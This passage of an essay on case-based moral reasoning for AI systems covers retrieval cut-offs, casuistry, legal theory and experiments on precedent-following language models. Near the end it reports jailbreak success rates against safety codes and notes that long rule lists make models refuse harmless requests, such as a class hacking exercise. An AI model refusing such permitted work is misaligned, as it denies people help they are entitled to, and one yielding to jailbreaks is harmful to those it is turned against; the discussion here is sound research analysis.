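S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + w9·s9, with weights that add up to 1

Someone has to choose the weights, which is again a judgment about what matters. But users can also look at the components one by one, for example to find engineers who had the same obligation and acted differently. A repository for chatbots could let users search in the same way for cases where the listener doesn't know that a machine is talking, whatever the conversation is about.

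Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested retrieval on 119 cases by checking whether the system found the precedents that the board had cited. The structured methods found them at 3 to 8 times the random baseline and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text. Rauch's (2026) doctoral dissertation on the same system, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports the same advantage over section embeddings.

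A system that does eight times better than chance can still be unreliable if a random draw rarely finds the right precedent. Suppose the system returns 10 cases and the baseline is a random draw of 10 from the other 118. The random draw would include a given precedent about 8% of the time. Three to eight times that rate is 25% to 68%, so even at the top of the range the system would miss about a third of the cited precedents. If it returned only five cases, the range would be 13% to 34%. Retrieval at these rates could be quite useful to a board member who reads the suggestions and knows the archive, but it isn't enough for a system that takes its verdicts from whatever it retrieves.

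The board's citations are also an imperfect answer key. The board may have overlooked relevant opinions, and a system that found one would get no credit. Nor can this kind of test show whether the system would notice that no earlier opinion applies, because it only measures whether the system finds precedents that exist.

### How to set a cut-off

Whatever the measure, builders have to decide which scores are too low. They can do this by hiding some judged cases from the system and checking how well the remaining ones predict the hidden verdicts. For each of these held-out cases, they record the score of the nearest stored case and whether its verdict is correct. Suppose 200 held-out cases give these invented results:

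| Score of the nearest stored case | Held-out cases | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 50 | 2 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 70 | 7 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 50 | 10 |
| Below 0.70 | 30 | 12 |

A builder who can accept one error in ten should use a cut-off of 0.80, the lowest in the table that keeps the combined error rate within 10%. At scores of 0.80 or higher, the nearest case is wrong 9 times out of 120, or 7.5%. At scores of 0.70 or higher, it is wrong 19 times out of 170, or 11%.

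With this cut-off, the system will treat 80 of the 200 cases as having no fitting precedent, even though the nearest case would have given the right verdict in 58 of them. The estimated error rate above the cut-off is also rough because it is based on only 120 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 14%.

Builders can also set a cut-off without any verdicts, by asking only whether a request looks unfamiliar. In machine learning this task is called out-of-distribution detection. One common method uses the distance from a new request x to its k-th nearest stored case, d_k(x), and flags the request if

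d_k(x) > t

With cosine similarity, the distance is 1 minus the score. If k is 5, the test uses d_5, the distance from a request to its fifth-nearest case, so a single stray case in the repository can't make a strange request look familiar. The builders compute d_5 for ordinary held-out cases and choose the threshold t so that 95% of these distances fall below it. A system that held only parking disputes would almost certainly flag the mother's chatbot under this test.

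By design, this system will flag about one ordinary request in 20. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many unfamiliar requests the system will catch. To estimate that, the builders can remove a whole topic from the repository, such as every case about a dead relative, recompute t, and count how many of the removed cases the system flags.

Held-out cases can mislead if they are too similar to the stored ones, as GPT-4's variants of the seed questions would be. If builders hold out one version of the mobile game question and leave the others in the repository, the held-out version will have very close neighbours, often with the right verdict. The system will then look more accurate than it is on real requests, and t will be so small that the system flags far too many of those requests. Builders can avoid this by holding out each seed question together with all its variants.

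In some fields the cut-off is easier to tune. Weitl-Harms, Hastings and Powell, in *Toward Automated Knowledge Discovery in Case-Based Reasoning*, built a chess player that reuses a stored move if the current board differs from the stored one by only a few pieces, and otherwise searches for a move. They tried limits of fewer than three, five and seven differing pieces in games against a strong chess engine, and could compare the limits by the results. A moral repository has no such results, so its builders depend on the held-out verdicts and on the people who gave them.

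### Near in wording, far apart in verdict

A similarity cut-off makes sense only if verdicts become less trustworthy as the nearest case gets more distant. That is plausible on average, and copying the most similar case worked well in the driving licence experiment. But even a small difference from the nearest case can reverse the verdict.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested such differences directly. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They then asked 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

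People's ratings differed by 2.2 points on average within each pair. Shaming the elder got −2.94 and shaving him got 0.48. A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners got 2.6, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones got −1.35. In eight of the 30 pairs, the average rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other, although in four of these it ended up within half a point of neutral. A system that copied the verdict on the nearest text would have been wrong in those eight, and the texts were probably similar enough to pass any text-based cut-off. These results don't show how often such errors would happen in real use, because the researchers wrote the pairs to change the meaning, and some are absurd, such as one in which a person closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito.

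A language model that selects precedents after retrieval might catch the difference, but language models can be less sensitive to rewording than people are. Schröder and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four models. The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original wordings, but at only .46 to .64 on the reworded scenarios. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly changed, at −3.82 for the shaving and −3.9 for the shaming. Ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, changed more, but still only about half as much as people's did.

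The researchers conclude that language models generalize by similarity of text, not meaning, but their evidence is narrower than that. They tested moral ratings, not the choice of precedents, and all four models are well behind current ones. Newer models may handle these pairs easily. Builders can check by running the same kind of test on the model that selects their precedents, with stored cases in place of the psychologists' scenarios.

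A distance cut-off can catch a request that is far from every case in the repository, but not one that is close to a stored case and differs in a decisive factor. Catching the second kind requires comparing factors and testing whether the stored cases leave the verdict open. The mother's chatbot may well be a request of this kind, since it could easily be similar enough to the memorial film to pass the cut-off. The system would then treat the request as familiar and help.

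## Deciding from distant cases

Analogical stretching means deciding a situation from stored cases that resemble it only weakly. A system does this if it helps to build the mother's chatbot because people once approved a memorial film. This isn't always a mistake, since people have to decide new situations somehow and old verdicts may be the best guide they have. But a stretched verdict looks just like a well-supported one unless somebody checks how the precedent relates to the new situation.

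A precedent can apply even if its wording differs greatly from that of the new case. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a distinction from Gentner's work on structure mapping. Two situations are literally similar if they share both surface features and relations. If they share mainly relations, the match is an analogy, and if they share mainly surface features, it is a mere appearance match. The verdict on the grandfather's poem applied readily to the museum's lighthouse keeper because every factor matched. The memorial film and the chatbot both involve a dead mother and a grieving family, but only the chatbot can reply.

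### Reasoning outward from clear cases

The fullest defence of deciding from distant cases comes from casuistry, a way of settling moral questions by comparing them with clear cases. Jesuit theologians practised it in the early modern period, and the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it for medical ethics in the 1980s. John Arras, a bioethicist who has both defended and criticized the method, describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*. Casuists hold that people are surer about particular cases, where their intuitions often agree, than about theory, where they argue endlessly.

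A casuist first lists who did what, where, how much and for how long, then compares these facts with paradigm cases, which are clear examples of right or wrong conduct. For research on human subjects, one paradigm is the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The less a new case resembles the paradigm in its decisive features, the less confident the casuist is in the verdict.

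Chen and Zhang's system gives each retrieved case that passes selection one vote, whether it is nearly identical to the new situation or barely relevant. A builder who wanted to follow the casuists would at least report lower confidence for the barely relevant ones.

Casuists also allow for situations that don't belong under any existing paradigm. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) calls placing a case in a series of similar ones "taxonomy". He uses "kinetics" for the way circumstances, some of them unprecedented, can turn a marginal case into a paradigm. On this view, people might stop treating the mother's chatbot as an odd sort of memorial film and decide that it is the first clear case of a new kind. Retrieval can do only taxonomy, because it places a request among the cases the system already has.

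The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends analogy in law because judges can use it without first agreeing on a full theory of what is right. He calls the results incompletely theorized agreements. Toulmin saw something similar on the first national commission on research ethics in the US. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its members often agreed on contentious questions, such as research on prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons. Caputo claims the same political advantage for cases. This advantage depends on people looking at the new case and finding that they agree. When a program extends an old verdict to a situation that none of them has seen, they have agreed only about the old situation.

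Stretching can also happen gradually. Suppose people approve the memorial film. The next family wants a synthetic voice to read the mother's letters in the film, another wants the film to answer a few fixed questions, and another wants it to answer anything. Each request is close to the one before. In a court, a judge reviews each step and can stop. But if a system stores its own verdicts as cases, as the retain step in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle allows, every new request will have a near neighbour. A similarity cut-off will then not detect how far the chain has moved from anything that people judged.

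### Which case comes first

According to *Theory and Bioethics*, casuists ask whether a new case resembles one paradigm more than another and, if so, whether the fit is close enough to justify confidence in the verdict. Arras objects that analogical reasoning "is not self-directed" and needs principles, or at least a sense of what is ethically relevant, to determine which resemblances count. In his chapter *Getting Down to Cases*, he raises the related problem of how casuists can tell which cases are morally significant.

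The mother's chatbot shows how much can depend on the starting case. If the memorial film comes first, the issue is how a family may remember its dead. If the shop's customer service chatbot comes first, the issue is whether a machine may pass for a human, and if the story about the dead dog does, it is how far adults may shield a child from the truth. Miller, in *Narrative and Casuistry*, a response to Arras, describes a paradigm as "a way of seeing" a moral case. The choice of paradigm therefore determines much of the moral judgment before anyone compares the details.

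Whoever describes a new case influences which paradigm it is compared with. Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), discusses a hospital patient with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis who insists on leaving his room to wander the corridors. The staff present him as a "problem patient", so the case becomes a conflict between his liberty and everyone else's safety. Arras complains that professionals wrote most such case studies, kept them to a few paragraphs and left out how the patient saw his illness. In obstetrics, he argues, the label "maternal/fetal conflicts" can hide conflicts between the mother and her doctors. A case-based AI system similarly relies on the user's description to retrieve cases. The older sibling writes the request about the mother's chatbot, and the 12-year-old has no say in the wording.

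Jonsen responds to the steering problem by relying on principles. He defines a paradigm as a case in which a principle applies most clearly and powerfully, so the casuist can use that principle to identify which features matter in the next case. This is sensible, but it loses some of the appeal of cases, because people who disagree about principles may also disagree about the paradigms. Arras describes a compromise in which neither principles nor cases come first. People use principles to guide verdicts on new cases, and use firm verdicts to correct the principles. A repository could support this if it recorded the reason for each verdict and let people revise it.

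Another reply is to use more than one starting case, or paradigm. Strong, in *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, lists five standard objections, including that casuistry gives different conclusions when the paradigm changes. He argues that four of the five fail against Jonsen's method, which compares the new case with a single paradigm, and that all five fail against a version that compares it with two or more. Using several paradigms does show how much the conclusion depends on the paradigm, because if the film and the shop lead to different conclusions, somebody has to explain which is closer to the new case. But somebody still has to choose the paradigms, and choosing several that agree would hide the dependence again.

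A system that retrieves 15 cases does not automatically meet Strong's standard. The 15 nearest texts could all be versions of one story, in which case the system would count a single paradigm 15 times. This is a particular risk if a language model filled the repository with variants of a few seed questions.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy raises a more radical doubt, denying that a feature must count the same way in every case. Lying is usually wrong, but on his view it can be good, for instance when someone lies to Nazis at the door about the people hiding upstairs. If he is right, a stored case can't establish that comfort will count in favour of helping the next time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more moderate philosophers answer that features reliably count the same way under standard circumstances. That should reassure builders about near cases, but it helps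 less with distant ones, where the circumstances may no longer be standard.

### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang tested whether following retrieved cases works better than following written rules, and published the full results in 2025. They used two tasks, which covered five groups in total. In the first task, people or a language model decided whether to keep or remove comments in the Reddit communities Games, Coronavirus and AmItheAsshole (where users ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts). The correct answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the second, people or the model rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups, people who had seen toxic content without being its target and people who had also been its target.

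The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers who resembled these groups. Some participants worked from the existing written guidelines. Others marked which of 15 retrieved cases applied, and the system based its verdict on the cases they marked. A version of GPT-4 did the same tasks. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using cases instead of rules.

| Group | With people | With a language model |
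|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In four groups, cases improved accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the model. Chen and Zhang suspect that AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators tend to be lenient even when a comment is ambiguous, which leaves less for cases to clarify. Its subject is the closest to ethics among the communities, but the task was to moderate comments, not to judge the conflicts they discuss.

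Participants who saw cases also gave their own decision, which could depart from the precedents they had marked. In the four successful groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based ones, so the benefit came from following the old verdicts rather than just reading them. In AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than rule-based ones, while decisions bound by precedent were not significantly more accurate. This may mean that people do better with some freedom when the retrieved cases are a poor guide, though it is one result from one community.

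The prompt made it easy for the language model to accept weak matches. It introduced each retrieved comment as a "similar comment" before asking whether it was relevant. It also defined a relevant decision as one where the two comments had "some similarities", a standard that almost any two comments from a gaming forum would meet.

If the model or the person rejects all 15 retrieved cases, the system still produces a verdict. It treats the result as a tie in which every case has zero votes, so the usual tie-break applies and the system follows the nearest case, even though that case has just been rejected as inapplicable. This is understandable in an experiment where every item needs an answer. In an assistant that handles moral requests, it would hide the clearest available sign that no case fits, because the verdict would look like any other.

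The experiment could hardly show how much harm this rule does, because the test cases weren't very new. For each group, Chen and Zhang shuffled one dataset and drew 10% of it as precedents and another 10% as test cases, so the system compared new comments about games with old ones from the same community. Some comments may still have had poor matches. Accuracy stopped improving after about three to five retrieved cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in Games. Chen and Zhang suspect that the difference depends on how densely the stored cases surround the new ones. A proper test of novelty would keep a whole topic out of the precedents and use it for the test cases, as builders can do when they set a cut-off.

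### Three refunds and their verdicts

A retrieved case contains both facts and a verdict, and a language model that reads it may respond to either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a refund request or claim, and three past cases, and told them to decide by applying the policy. Their main experiments used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, including those of Airbnb and the game store Steam. They chose close calls, requests that the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some tries and denied in others.

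In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game because an update removed the cooperative mode advertised on the store page. The customer has played for three hours, over the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, so the decision is discretionary. The researchers showed DeepSeek three near-copies of this request. When all three were recorded as denied, the model approved the new request in none of six tries. When the researchers changed only the recorded verdicts to approvals, it approved the request in all six.

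The most important comparison for distant cases used the same 65 requests in two conditions. The three past cases were near-copies of the request in one condition and near-copies of a different request under the same policy in the other. The table shows the change in DeepSeek's approval rate in percentage points.

| Change to the three past cases | Near-copies of the request | Another request's cases |
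|---|---|---|
| Recorded verdicts switched from deny to approve | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts that support denial replaced with facts that support approval, no verdicts shown | −29.0 | −22.3 |

The recorded verdicts had much less influence when the cases were less similar, and the 95% interval for the 9.0-point effect extends down to zero. The facts of the past cases kept much more of their influence, and they worked in the opposite direction from the verdicts. When the past cases deserved approval, the model was less likely to approve the new request.

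Yao and colleagues offer two explanations: comparing the request with cases that clearly qualify may reveal what it lacks, or those cases may raise the standard for approval. They also checked whether the model was just correcting its mistakes, using 39 requests on which human annotators had reached a clear verdict. The facts lowered approval by about 24 points whether the annotators thought the request should be approved or denied, so correction can't fully explain the drop.

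In a real system, a past case usually comes with both its facts and a verdict that fits them. The paper's averages let us calculate the combined effect. When the cases were near-copies of the request, three rightly approved ones produced about 17 points more approvals than three rightly denied ones. When the cases came from another request, the rightly approved ones produced about 7 points fewer. The second figure is rough and may not differ from zero, but it doesn't suggest that weakly matching precedents move decisions towards their own verdict.

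Because of this effect, stretching an analogy to a weak match can push a model's decision in the wrong direction. A model that reads three harmless memorial films before deciding on the mother's chatbot could become less willing to help, because the chatbot looks bad beside them, and could still cite the films in its answer. The vote in Chen and Zhang's system avoids this effect because the model judges each past case separately and never makes the final decision. However, every weak match that gets through counts as a full vote.

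None of this is direct evidence about ethics. A refund policy has time limits and listed exceptions, and the past cases helped apply it, whereas a system using a moral repository may have to decide without any such text. The other request's cases also came from the same policy, so they were probably much closer to the new request than the memorial film is to the chatbot. The comparison tested only DeepSeek, which answered without reasoning first. In a separate test on invented policies, reasoning reduced the effect of switching the verdicts, from 55.1 to 37.5 points. The result also depends on the selection of close calls, since switching the verdicts on another request's cases moved approval by only 4.0 points outside that selection. Moral requests without a precedent may often be close calls, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

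### Whether language models turn down a bad analogy

Selecting cases protects a system from stretching them only if the selector is willing to reject some. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) compared GPT-4, as of September 2024, with 199 business school students. The students and the model each received two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. In the other, sailors believe that dolphins push drowning people to safety, because they never hear from the people whom dolphins pushed out to sea.

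The participants then got one of two business problems. In one, a factory needed supplies that couldn't all be sent by one route, which fitted the tumour story. In the other, a training programme had worked well in a voluntary pilot that people could leave, but failed once it became compulsory, which fitted the dolphin story. After a first attempt, they received a hint that they could use one of the stories.

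Before the hint, GPT-4 never reported using either story. After the hint, it reported using the right story in all 30 runs and also the wrong one in 29. Students given the hint used the wrong story in only 12 of 92 chances, but they also missed the right one most of the time. GPT-4's recall after the hint was therefore perfect (it missed no correct analogy), but its precision was about 0.5 (about half the analogies it claimed were correct). The students' precision was 0.67 for one story and 0.75 for the other, with recall of 0.26 and 0.39.

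Most of GPT-4's false analogies relied on surface features. For the factory on the coast, it drew on the dolphins and suggested transporting goods with underwater drones. The students' errors more often involved misunderstanding cause and effect. GPT-4 still solved the problems more often than the students did, so a good answer can come with a false analogy. This is harmless in a puzzle with a known solution, but in a moral case the analogy may be the only support for the answer.

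Puranam and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used whatever stories it had because the hint implied that it should. A case-based system always gives such a hint, because it shows the model retrieved cases and describes them as similar, as Chen and Zhang's prompt does.

This study used two stories and one old model, and current models may well ignore the dolphins. Some later work is more favourable. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares how people and models complete word analogies, such as "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?" Raters scored the models' answer, "shock", at 6.38 for how well it preserved the relation, and the best human answer, "chaos", at 5.62. But a model that is good at completing analogies can still accept a bad one, and the models had no reason to refuse in this task.

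The less favourable evidence is mostly old. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews a 2023 benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies with deliberately confusing wrong options. GPT-4 and related models often chose an answer with the wrong structure. The review also reports that models can change their analogies when someone rewords the prompt or adds a distraction. The benchmark results are too old to reliably predict how a 2026 model will perform.

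Builders can test their own model by writing moral cases patterned on the story sets in *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025). Each set has a source story, a second story with the same underlying relations, and a distractor that resembles the source in its wording. Builders can then count how often the model accepts the distractor as a precedent.

### Testing an extension

The most basic check that can help to tell whether an old verdict soundly extends to a new case is to state the reason for the verdict and see whether it still holds. Suppose people approved the memorial film because the family wanted to remember the mother and every viewer would know what they were watching. The boy won't know what he is talking to, so that reason doesn't apply to him. Suppose they rejected the shop's chatbot because customers should know whether a person is answering them. That reason does apply to the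 boy, perhaps more strongly. But the shop had no grieving child to comfort and no family that agreed, so its verdict doesn't show that the reason outweighs the boy's comfort and his family's agreement.

A second check, following Strong, is to start from a different case and see whether the answer changes. The film, the shop and the dead dog each lead to a different answer, so the cases haven't settled the request. The cases conflict less over the museum's audio guide. The grandfather's poem supports it, and the shop's verdict gives no reason against it, because a sign tells visitors that the voice is synthetic.

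Somebody can also describe the situation from another person's side. The boy might say, "My family made a program that pretends to be my mother, and everyone knew except me." Retrieval would then probably return cases about betrayal and family secrets, and few about memorial films. If the verdict changes with the narrator, it depended more on the description than on the situation.

The refund experiment suggests a check that a program can run automatically. The program decides the request three times: with the film recorded as approved, with it recorded as refused, and without it. If the film doesn't apply, the three answers should match, apart from random variation, which can be measured by repeating the runs. If they differ by more than that, the film is influencing a decision it doesn't support. The builders can also add a parking dispute labeled as a similar past case. If the model treats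 the dispute as relevant, they shouldn't let that model choose precedents for other decisions.

For the mother's chatbot, a careful selector would reject the memorial film, reject the dog as too different, and treat the shop's case as raising a relevant reason without deciding the matter, which leaves no precedents. Under Chen and Zhang's tie-break, the system would then return to the nearest retrieved case, the memorial film, and help to build the chatbot.

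## Falling back on rules or trained judgment

If the builders remove Chen and Zhang's tie-break, a system that has rejected every retrieved case has no precedent left to follow. Its language model will still produce an answer, because it writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far, whether or not that text includes precedents. Caputo gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will probably continue with "time". The request for the mother's chatbot also has a likely continuation, even though nobody has judged a request like it.

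When a case-based AI system finds no close precedent, the model's response depends on any written rules the builders have put in the prompt and on the model's dispositions, the tendencies to help, refuse or hedge that it acquired in training. People can read a rule, argue about it and edit it before the next request arrives, but they can see a disposition only in what the model does, and changing it usually means more training.

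Rules and trained judgment often mix, because developers use written rules to train a model's dispositions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model rates candidate answers against a list of written principles, and training then makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The finished model acts on what it learned from the principles even if the prompt never mentions them.

The switch to a fallback is also easy to miss. MoralDM, the program that compared a food convoy with a road safety budget, passed a dilemma to a separate module of moral rules when no stored case fitted, so its builders could see which part had decided. But a language model writes the same sort of confident paragraph whether or not it has precedents. To tell the difference, builders have to record, for each verdict, whether any precedent remained after selection.

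### What a rule settles in advance

The argument for rules is that they apply to situations nobody has judged. A case helps only with situations that are similar to it in relevant ways, but a rule applies to anything that fits its wording. For example, a rule against helping people make nerve gas works without any judged requests about nerve gas, and it would cover a new nerve gas invented next year.

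As Caputo explains, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a fringe where its meaning is uncertain. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He didn't think lawmakers could remove it by adding definitions or rules of interpretation, because those also consist of general words. In the fringe, a judge has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives" in light of what society is trying to achieve. Hart thought this was partly good, since it lets judges respond to situations that lawmakers didn't foresee.

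Rules can still be clear in new situations. The ban on vehicles covers a car model that comes out long after the ban was written. Rules become unclear when a new situation separates features that used to go together. Most vehicles are large, fast and dangerous to pedestrians, but the toy car is a vehicle with none of these features. The rule "do not deceive the user" is similarly unclear in the case of the mother's chatbot, because the user is the older sibling, who knows the truth, and the person who will be deceived never writes to the assistant that builds the chatbot.

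A clearer rule can have the opposite problem and forbid harmless requests. "Never help anyone deceive a child" plainly covers both the mother's chatbot and a request for help hiding a child's surprise birthday party. Jin and colleagues give a more realistic example, an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A model with a rule to refuse all requests for cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise harms nobody.

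Rules cover more situations than cases do, but a rule's wording can fit a situation that its writers never considered. This can make a gap harder to see, because the system reports the rule and applies it without any sign that they hadn't considered it. With cases, a careful search that finds no fitting one can at least reveal that nobody has judged the situation.

### Dworkin's reply

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that the law also contains principles of justice and fairness, which still guide judges when no rule settles a case, so judges are not left to choose freely. Caputo describes the method in steps. The judge drafts several principles that could each decide the dispute. She drops those that conflict with most of the important precedents, and any that state no principle of justice, however well they match past decisions. The remaining principles must then fit the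 community's wider body of law. If more than one is left, she picks the one that shows the community's decisions in the best moral light.

For the mother's chatbot, the record might consist of the memorial film (help), the story about the dog (help, but suggest telling the truth) and the shop's chatbot (refuse). The judge drops the principle "Help with anything that involves film-making" because it matches the first verdict but gives no moral reason for it. Two other principles remain. "A family may decide how to remember its dead" explains the verdict on the film and does not apply to the shop. The shop verdict is explained by "People should know whether they are talking to a machine", which is also consistent with helping with the film. The judge can keep both principles for these cases, but they conflict in the boy's case.

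One judge might decide that a family's authority over how it grieves is most attractive when nobody in the family is being deceived. She would then help only if the boy knows what he is talking to. Another might put more weight on protecting a 12-year-old and refuse even if he knows. Both judges can use Dworkin's method to answer a question the precedents left open, though they reach different answers.

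Dworkin more or less accepted this. He wrote that each judge comes to rely on their own working conception of the law, so that judgments become "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". That may be tolerable in a court, where judges publish their reasons and other judges can overrule them. It is less tolerable for developers who want to know beforehand what a model will do.

Caputo compares the two parts of Dworkin's method to two stages of training a language model. Checking a principle against past decisions resembles pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text. Choosing the morally best reading resembles the later training that steers the model towards certain values. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because Dworkin's judge rejects a pattern that reflects no principle of justice, while pretraining fits whatever patterns the text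 contains, including prejudices.

Sunstein objects to principles because he thinks judges can use a broad one to argue for almost any result. This objection matters most when precedents are scarce. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited an analogy, but in Sunstein's view he was really reasoning from the general public welfare and never tested that idea against more modest principles that would also have explained the earlier cases.

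This suggests that a system could use distant cases to test a principle, even when they are too different to decide the request by themselves. It could decide the case of the mother's chatbot from a principle and then apply the same principle to the film, the dog and the shop. If "comfort justifies deception" would also have allowed the shop to deceive lonely customers, the principle is flawed.

### One principle for everything

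Developers could try to avoid gaps by making a rule so general that it covers every situation. Caputo reports that Kundu and colleagues from the Constitutional AI team trained models with one principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity, and compared them with models trained on a more detailed constitution. The single principle worked surprisingly well, and even produced a model that detected harmful answers better than one trained on human feedback. But the more specific principles gave the researchers better control over the behaviours named in them.

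Such a rule applies to any request, because one can always ask whether helping would be good for humanity. But Kundu and colleagues themselves called it a "potentially huge problem" that the principle leaves its interpretation to the AI system. As with Caputo's example of telling a model to be just and fair, the meaning comes from the training text and probably varies with language, culture and period. Under this principle, the mother's chatbot would do whatever it already treats as good for the boy and his family, so the decision depends on its trained judgment and the rule adds little.

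### Principles that get their meaning from cases

Professions write their own codes of conduct, which fall between a detailed code and a single vague principle. Rauch notes that professions also build up decided cases, which practitioners treat as precedent. This makes it possible to study how much a code depends on the cases.

*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) describes a program called SIROCCO that uses a large set of professional ethics cases. An intensional definition gives a condition, such as an even number being divisible by two, while an extensional definition lists the instances, as when we define the Nordic countries by naming them. McLaren argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define an ethical principle intensionally so that someone could simply deduce what it requires. Experts still apply principles, and when they explain a decision,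 they often link a principle to specific facts of the case. Together, these links form an extensional definition of the principle.

For example, a code may tell engineers to put public safety first, but that principle alone doesn't settle whether a hypothetical engineer must report a cracked beam in a part of the building her contract doesn't cover. If an ethics board cites the principle in deciding that she must, the case helps define what the principle means in practice. The next engineer who finds a fault outside her contract can learn more from how the board applied the principle than from the code's wording.

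SIROCCO takes a new case and retrieves the principles and past cases that might be relevant to it. McLaren tested whether the experts' links matter with an ablation experiment, comparing the full program with a version that ignored them. That version was worse at predicting the relevant principles and past cases. The full program also did better than a text search without the links.

Principles seem to get some of their practical meaning from past cases, so a gap in the cases can also be a gap in the rules. Suppose the principle is "do not deceive vulnerable people" and the judged cases linked to it all concern fraud and fake charities. Those cases would help the system judge a new kind of fraud, but not a request from a family who want to deceive a child because they love the child. The builders might think they had a fallback for such requests because the principle's wording seems to cover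 them.

But SIROCCO only predicted which principles and cases deserved attention, not which verdict was right. It also dates from 2003, when a program had little way to connect the word "safety" to a cracked beam except through links a board had recorded. Current language models are trained on many descriptions of faulty buildings and can often make the connection themselves, so they depend less on those links. But where the links are missing, the models take the meaning of a word like "safety" from their training text, which is what worried Kundu and colleagues about their single principle.

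### Adding more rules

Developers could respond to gaps by writing longer codes. Jin and colleagues compared a long safety code with a short rule plus cases. The code described 12 categories of hazard, with examples, from violent crime to election misinformation. The short rule was little more than an instruction to reflect well on social norms and the law. Besides the jailbreaks, the researchers tested plain harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The table shows the percentage of these plain requests that each model answered.

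| Model | No safety instructions | Long code | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, smaller | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| LLaMA-3, larger | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Deepthought | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The long code improved two of the models and made the smaller LLaMA model slightly worse. The differences for the LLaMA models are all small because those models already refused nearly every plain request. The larger LLaMA model showed a clearer difference under a persuasion-based jailbreak, which succeeded 51% of the time with the long code and 39% with either the cases or no instructions.

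The long code made the models less helpful on harmless requests that can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues think the code makes a model focus on words that resemble a listed hazard.

Their idea that the list also distracts a model from hazards it leaves out is plausible, but the overall scores can't confirm it because they don't separate listed hazards from unlisted ones. The code's wording may also contribute. The code tells the model to comply if a request doesn't violate the rules, so a model that obeys it literally should help with anything harmful that the writers forgot to prohibit.

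A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cases. The long code had no cases, but it was also longer than the short rule with cases, and the researchers didn't test the short rule alone. Some of the advantage may therefore come from brevity. Small models may have particular trouble with long instructions, and the researchers worried that length would hurt some of them. The cases were also illustrations supplied by the researchers, not precedents retrieved for each request, so the experiment doesn't show how a repository of cases would perform.

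Jin and colleagues also had models write out their safety reasoning using either the codes or the cases, then trained them on the results. The test prompts contained no safety instructions, so the models had to rely on what they had learned. With the smaller LLaMA model, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 44% before training to 38% after training with codes and 30% after training with cases. With Deepthought, the rates after training were nearly the same, at 80% with codes and 79% with cases.

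Training on cases reduced the share of harmless requests that the models answered, from 88.0% to 85.2% for LLaMA and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought. The researchers then developed Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment, a method that rewards the model for its own outputs during training. Complying with a harmful request scores −1, refusing without any reasoning scores 0, and refusing with reasoning scores 1. After training on 500 harmful requests, the LLaMA model complied with the jailbreak 20% of the time and answered 89.1% of harmless requests. Deepthought still complied 76% of the time but answered 91.2% of harmless requests.

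The results for LLaMA are encouraging for trained judgment, because the model became harder to trick without refusing more harmless requests. They are weaker evidence about the value of cases, since the researchers compared the new method only with the untrained model and with other training that used cases. They also don't show that the model reasons well about new moral questions. The reward checked only that some reasoning was present, and every training request was one that the model should refuse, which isn't obviously true of the request for the mother's chatbot.

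### Training a moral outlook

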